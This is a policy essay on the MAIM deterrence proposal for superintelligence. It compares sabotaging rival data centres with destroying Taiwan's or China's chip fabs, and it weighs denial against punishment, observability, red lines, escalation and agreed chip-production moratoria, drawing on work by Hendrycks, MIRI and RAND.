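The name MAIM alludes to nuclear mutual assured destruction, which deters an attack by threatening retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) instead describes MAIM as preemption and compares it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The deterrent is the risk of losing the project, so it works even if the developer can't tell who sabotaged it.

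The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is doing.
2. Covert sabotage by insiders or hackers.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project's infrastructure.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with the mildest steps gives the developer a chance to back down. For this to stay stable, both sides have to understand the steps well enough not to mistake limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They also need a way to tell dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI, perhaps through inspections. Data centres should be far from cities, and AI chips should be kept from rogue actors. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation.

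In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely sabotage-based deterrence is to work. He assumes for simplicity that America leads in AI and China does the sabotage. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The inputs are guesses, but they show how each step can be likely while all three together are unlikely.

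### Fabs in the MAIM proposal

In their proposal, Hendrycks and his co-authors list tampering at chip fabrication plants as a form of covert sabotage. They discuss Taiwan elsewhere, as a weakness in the West's chip supply, and don't propose destroying its fabs to stop an AI project.

Tampering with a fab is quiet and could be fairly limited, so it belongs near the bottom of the escalation ladder. But demolishing the fab would be an act of war against everyone who buys from it.

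Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to the idea of a cutoff. They cite the fragile hardware supply chain as one reason states could sabotage frontier AI, and say powerful states could block the best AI hardware "for months or years". Estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip production suggest this is, if anything, an understatement. But blocking new hardware only stops a project that still needs it.

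MAIM depends on both countries being vulnerable. Each has data centres that the other could attack, but America relies on Taiwan's fabs far more than China does. It is therefore consistent to want data centres to stay vulnerable while treating a vulnerable chip supply as a problem.

### A fab and a data centre compared

| | Disabling a data centre | Destroying Taiwan's fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Work at the site stops at once | Chips may arrive for up to four months, then growth slows for years |
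| Precision | Can single out one project | Hits every company that buys from the fabs |
| Reversibility | Weeks or months, if other chips are available | Years |
| Visibility | Hidden for some cyberattacks, obvious for missiles | Obvious |
| Who is harmed | Mainly the developer and other users of the site | Taiwanese workers, AI companies and buyers of phones and computers |

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an American lab with 7 million H100-equivalents is six months from finishing a system that China considers intolerable, and China destroys Taiwan's fabs. America would have expected about 13 million new H100-equivalents in those six months, and as many as 8 million could still arrive because they were already in production. In that case, the country would have 52 million H100-equivalents instead of 57 million, or 9 percent fewer, and the lab would still have all the chips it was using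 for its training run.

The attack would limit how large American projects could become. The whole country has 52 million H100-equivalents, so this lab could grow about sevenfold at most, and only by taking every other user's chips. If its system needed 100 million, the lab would have to wait years for new fabs and packaging plants, but the attack would hardly affect a system that needed 10 million. MAIM is meant to stop projects that are close to success, and those presumably already have most of the chips they need, so the attack would probably not delay them much.

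An attack on the lab's data centre could stop the training run that day, though perhaps not for long. Developers save copies of a model during training, and *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, points out that they could go back to an earlier copy after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a developer could rebuild the site or move its training elsewhere.

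Destroying Taiwan's fabs would make that recovery harder, so later attacks on data centres would do more lasting damage. At the 2026 pace, America gets another million H100-equivalents every two weeks, so it could quickly replace the chips in a wrecked data centre of that size. After a cutoff, it would get almost no new chips for a year, and the lab would have to take replacements from other users. Combining the two kinds of attack might make sense in a long war against American AI as a whole, although America would still have more than 40 million H100-equivalents to move around.

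A destroyed fab is also useless for bargaining. A state that keeps interrupting a rival's training can offer to stop in exchange for inspections, but it can't offer to bring back a fab. A blockade would suit MAIM better because China could lift it.

### Denial and punishment

MIRI distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. Denial makes a forbidden project likely to fail, while punishment does enough harm in response that the project isn't worth pursuing even if it succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial. Destroying the fabs would mostly be punishment, since a project that already had its chips would probably survive.

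A government deciding whether to go ahead with a project could reason as follows. Let s be the chance that the project succeeds despite sabotage, G the gain from success, and P the cost of any punishment beyond losing the project. Going ahead looks worthwhile if

s × G > P

Attacks on the project's data centres reduce s. Destroying Taiwan's fabs leaves s almost unchanged in the short run but raises P.

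The punishment would have to be severe to deter a country from pursuing superintelligence. Suppose American leaders valued being the only country with superintelligence at five years of economic output. McKinsey's confidential report estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 percent. If that loss lasted a year, the threat of it would deter them only if they thought their project had less than about a 2 percent chance of success. A longer disruption or a wider war would cost much more, so the real threshold would be higher. But a government that expected superintelligence to make it rich and secure probably wouldn't give up the project to protect its chip supply.

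The same inequality shows a weakness in denial. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND objected that a state loses its AI project by halting it, much as it would if a rival sabotaged it. If P is zero, any chance of success justifies trying.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money and effort on protecting its project, which would slow it down. By ignoring repeated warnings, it would also reveal its intentions and give its rivals time to decide on a stronger response. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state expecting all this would race whatever the consequences. This is reasonable, but it relies on rivals being able to increase the pressure gradually, which is hard to do by destroying a fab.

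MIRI thinks sabotage would only delay a determined rival, so states would be tempted to add punishment. It expects deterrence that includes punishment to be less stable, because attacks on targets outside the AI project are more likely to escalate.

### Whose AI would the threat hurt?

China could credibly threaten American AI by threatening Taiwan's fabs, but if America made the same threat to stop a Chinese project, it would mainly be putting its own AI at risk.

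Beijing may also see Taiwan as a safer target than the United States, where most American data centres are. Taiwan is much closer, and China considers it Chinese territory. An attack on the fabs could therefore seem like a middle step between secretly sabotaging American labs and firing missiles at American data centres.

China would be making a dangerous mistake if it attacked Taiwan's fabs to avoid attacking data centres. MIRI's example of deterrence is America's effort to prevent a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The implicit red line is the start of an attack, so China would cross it by striking the fabs to enforce its own red line on AI. Delaney notes that further attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan. An attack on the fabs might therefore lead quickly to attacks on data centres.

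Deterrence also requires a believable promise not to attack if the other side complies. China would struggle to make one, because it wants Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with AI. America could slow its AI labs and still lose the fabs a year later. American leaders might sensibly respond to the threat by moving chip production out of Taiwan faster instead of restraining their AI companies.

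### Striking fabs on the mainland

The equivalent targets for America would be the fabs in mainland China where SMIC and Huawei make processors and CXMT makes memory. Destroying them would slow Chinese AI without reducing America's supply of AI chips, as long as Taiwan could still deliver.

The United States would gain little for now by destroying the fabs that make Huawei's chips. If both countries kept adding compute at their 2026 pace, China would have about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. Without Huawei's output it would have about 4.3 million, and America's lead would grow from 16:1 to about 22:1. A dangerous Chinese project would keep running on the chips it already had, just as an American one would after the loss of Taiwan. The fabs would be a more important target by 2030 if Huawei's output came anywhere near Epoch AI's optimistic forecast.

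Destroying fabs is militarily easier than attacking all of China's AI data centres, because there are far fewer fabs. RAND's Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that dozens of highly advanced fabs make most of the world's new AI compute, and only some of those are in China.

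But America would be attacking the territory of a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat of escalation could deter attacks on AI projects. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said America might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Beijing could consider missile strikes on its most important factories at least as serious. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, but an American president could hardly rely on that. Several of the main Chinese fabs are also in or near big cities, so an attack could kill many people who had nothing to do with AI.

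America can hold these fabs back much more safely by withholding machines, spare parts and chemicals. This would also be too slow to stop a nearly finished project, but it wouldn't start a war.

### Can states see when to strike?

MAIM can work only if governments know roughly how advanced a rival's AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that finding this out is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. Hendrycks is the magazine's editor-in-chief, and it also published his reply with Khoja. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might hide data centres or spread training across many sites. Even if it hid nothing, a rival might not be able to tell how dangerous its models were.

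Inspections would help states detect violations, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because to threaten sabotage in response to a violation, a state has to be able to detect it, and it may need inspections for that.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. They also note that most AI labs have lax security, so foreign intelligence services can learn a lot about them. The second point is stronger, because even if a race would be dangerous without MAIM, threats of sabotage wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

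Fabs are much easier to watch than AI models, but their output is weak evidence of whether any lab is close to superintelligence. A government therefore couldn't determine when to act by watching fabs.

### Is there a clear red line?

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual. A country could move towards superintelligence in steps so small that none of them seemed worth a war. Critics call this salami slicing. Hendrycks has suggested setting a clear limit at a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

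David Abecassis of MIRI thinks AI could get from there to superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They also argue that a vague red line can deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

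Fab destruction would be a bad response even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the timing. A three-month recursion could be over before chip deliveries stopped, and the shortage might affect only the final eight months of a year-long one.

### Could sabotage reach enough of the chips?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down, because AI chips come in different types and belong to different organisations. It compares the problem with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and is considered a success, though it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises simulating an AI race, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. MIRI's author hadn't seen even physical strikes stop AI development in these games, though he admits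 the sample is limited.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. They argue that protecting these sites against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and effort that a company doing it would fall behind its competitors. This is probably true of the biggest training runs for now, but the argument would be weaker if developers learned to spread a run over many smaller sites.

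Chip production is more concentrated than the data centres that use the chips. This is the best argument for targeting fabs, but it applies only if the goal is to slow the whole industry rather than to stop the project that prompted the attack.

### Escalation and the case for resilience

Mazarr thinks the worst feature of MAIM is that both sides would be ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for this danger and argue that agreed steps and regular communication would reduce it.

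Much of the disagreement is about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no country would suddenly gain complete dominance. If he is right, there would rarely be a good moment for a preventive attack. If recursive self-improvement by AI could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one within months, his approach would look much riskier.

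He wants America and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their AI infrastructure harder to disable by dispersing it, protecting it and building in spare capacity. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, likewise want a more resilient AI ecosystem that could survive a dangerous transition.

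For chips, resilience would mean more fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan. Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM disagree about whether data centres should stay vulnerable, but they could agree on building these plants. If America needed Taiwan's fabs less, China would gain less by destroying them, while both countries' data centres would be as exposed as before.

### Shutting fabs by agreement

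MIRI would move the red line back from advanced AI research to something other countries can see, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Barnett and his co-authors, also at MIRI, describe one version, a *Chip Production Moratorium*, in which governments would agree to stop production of new AI chips everywhere, including in mainland China.

Shutting down fabs is appealing because cheating would be hard to hide. Barnett and colleagues say a country could use satellite images and electricity monitoring to check that a rival's fabs were shut, and that this would need no new technology. Inspecting a fab that was still running would take significantly more work, and chips that enforce limits on their own use don't yet have working prototypes.

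The red line would also give rivals months to object after a country restarted its fabs, before the first new chips were running.

Shutting the fabs down completely would be very expensive, because they also make processors for phones and computers. Governments might want to keep producing those, but then satellite monitoring wouldn't be enough, because AI chips need so few wafers that a country could hide a large output among its phone chips. Inspectors would have to check what each fab was making. They could also monitor packaging plants and the production of high-bandwidth memory, most of which goes into AI chips.

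The countries would also have to accept their relative positions. A moratorium at the end of 2026 would freeze America's compute lead at about 13 to 1, so China would have to give up its hope of catching up, while America would forgo the growth in compute it expected. China might reasonably demand limits on how America used its existing chips, which would be much harder to verify than a fab's closure.

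A moratorium would be less effective the later it started. Barnett and his co-authors wrote in July 2025 that the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet, and that a moratorium might delay such AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or algorithms. That looks optimistic after another year of fast growth in compute and better algorithms.

An agreed shutdown would keep the fabs, machines and staff in place, so production could resume if the danger passed or the agreement collapsed. Barnett and his co-authors say a state could impose a moratorium on its own as a last resort, though they hope the possibility would encourage rivals to cooperate. Destroying a fab restarted in breach of an agreement would at least stop the forbidden activity. Destroying Taiwan's fabs without an agreement would leave fabs in mainland China, South Korea and Arizona free to keep making AI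 chips.
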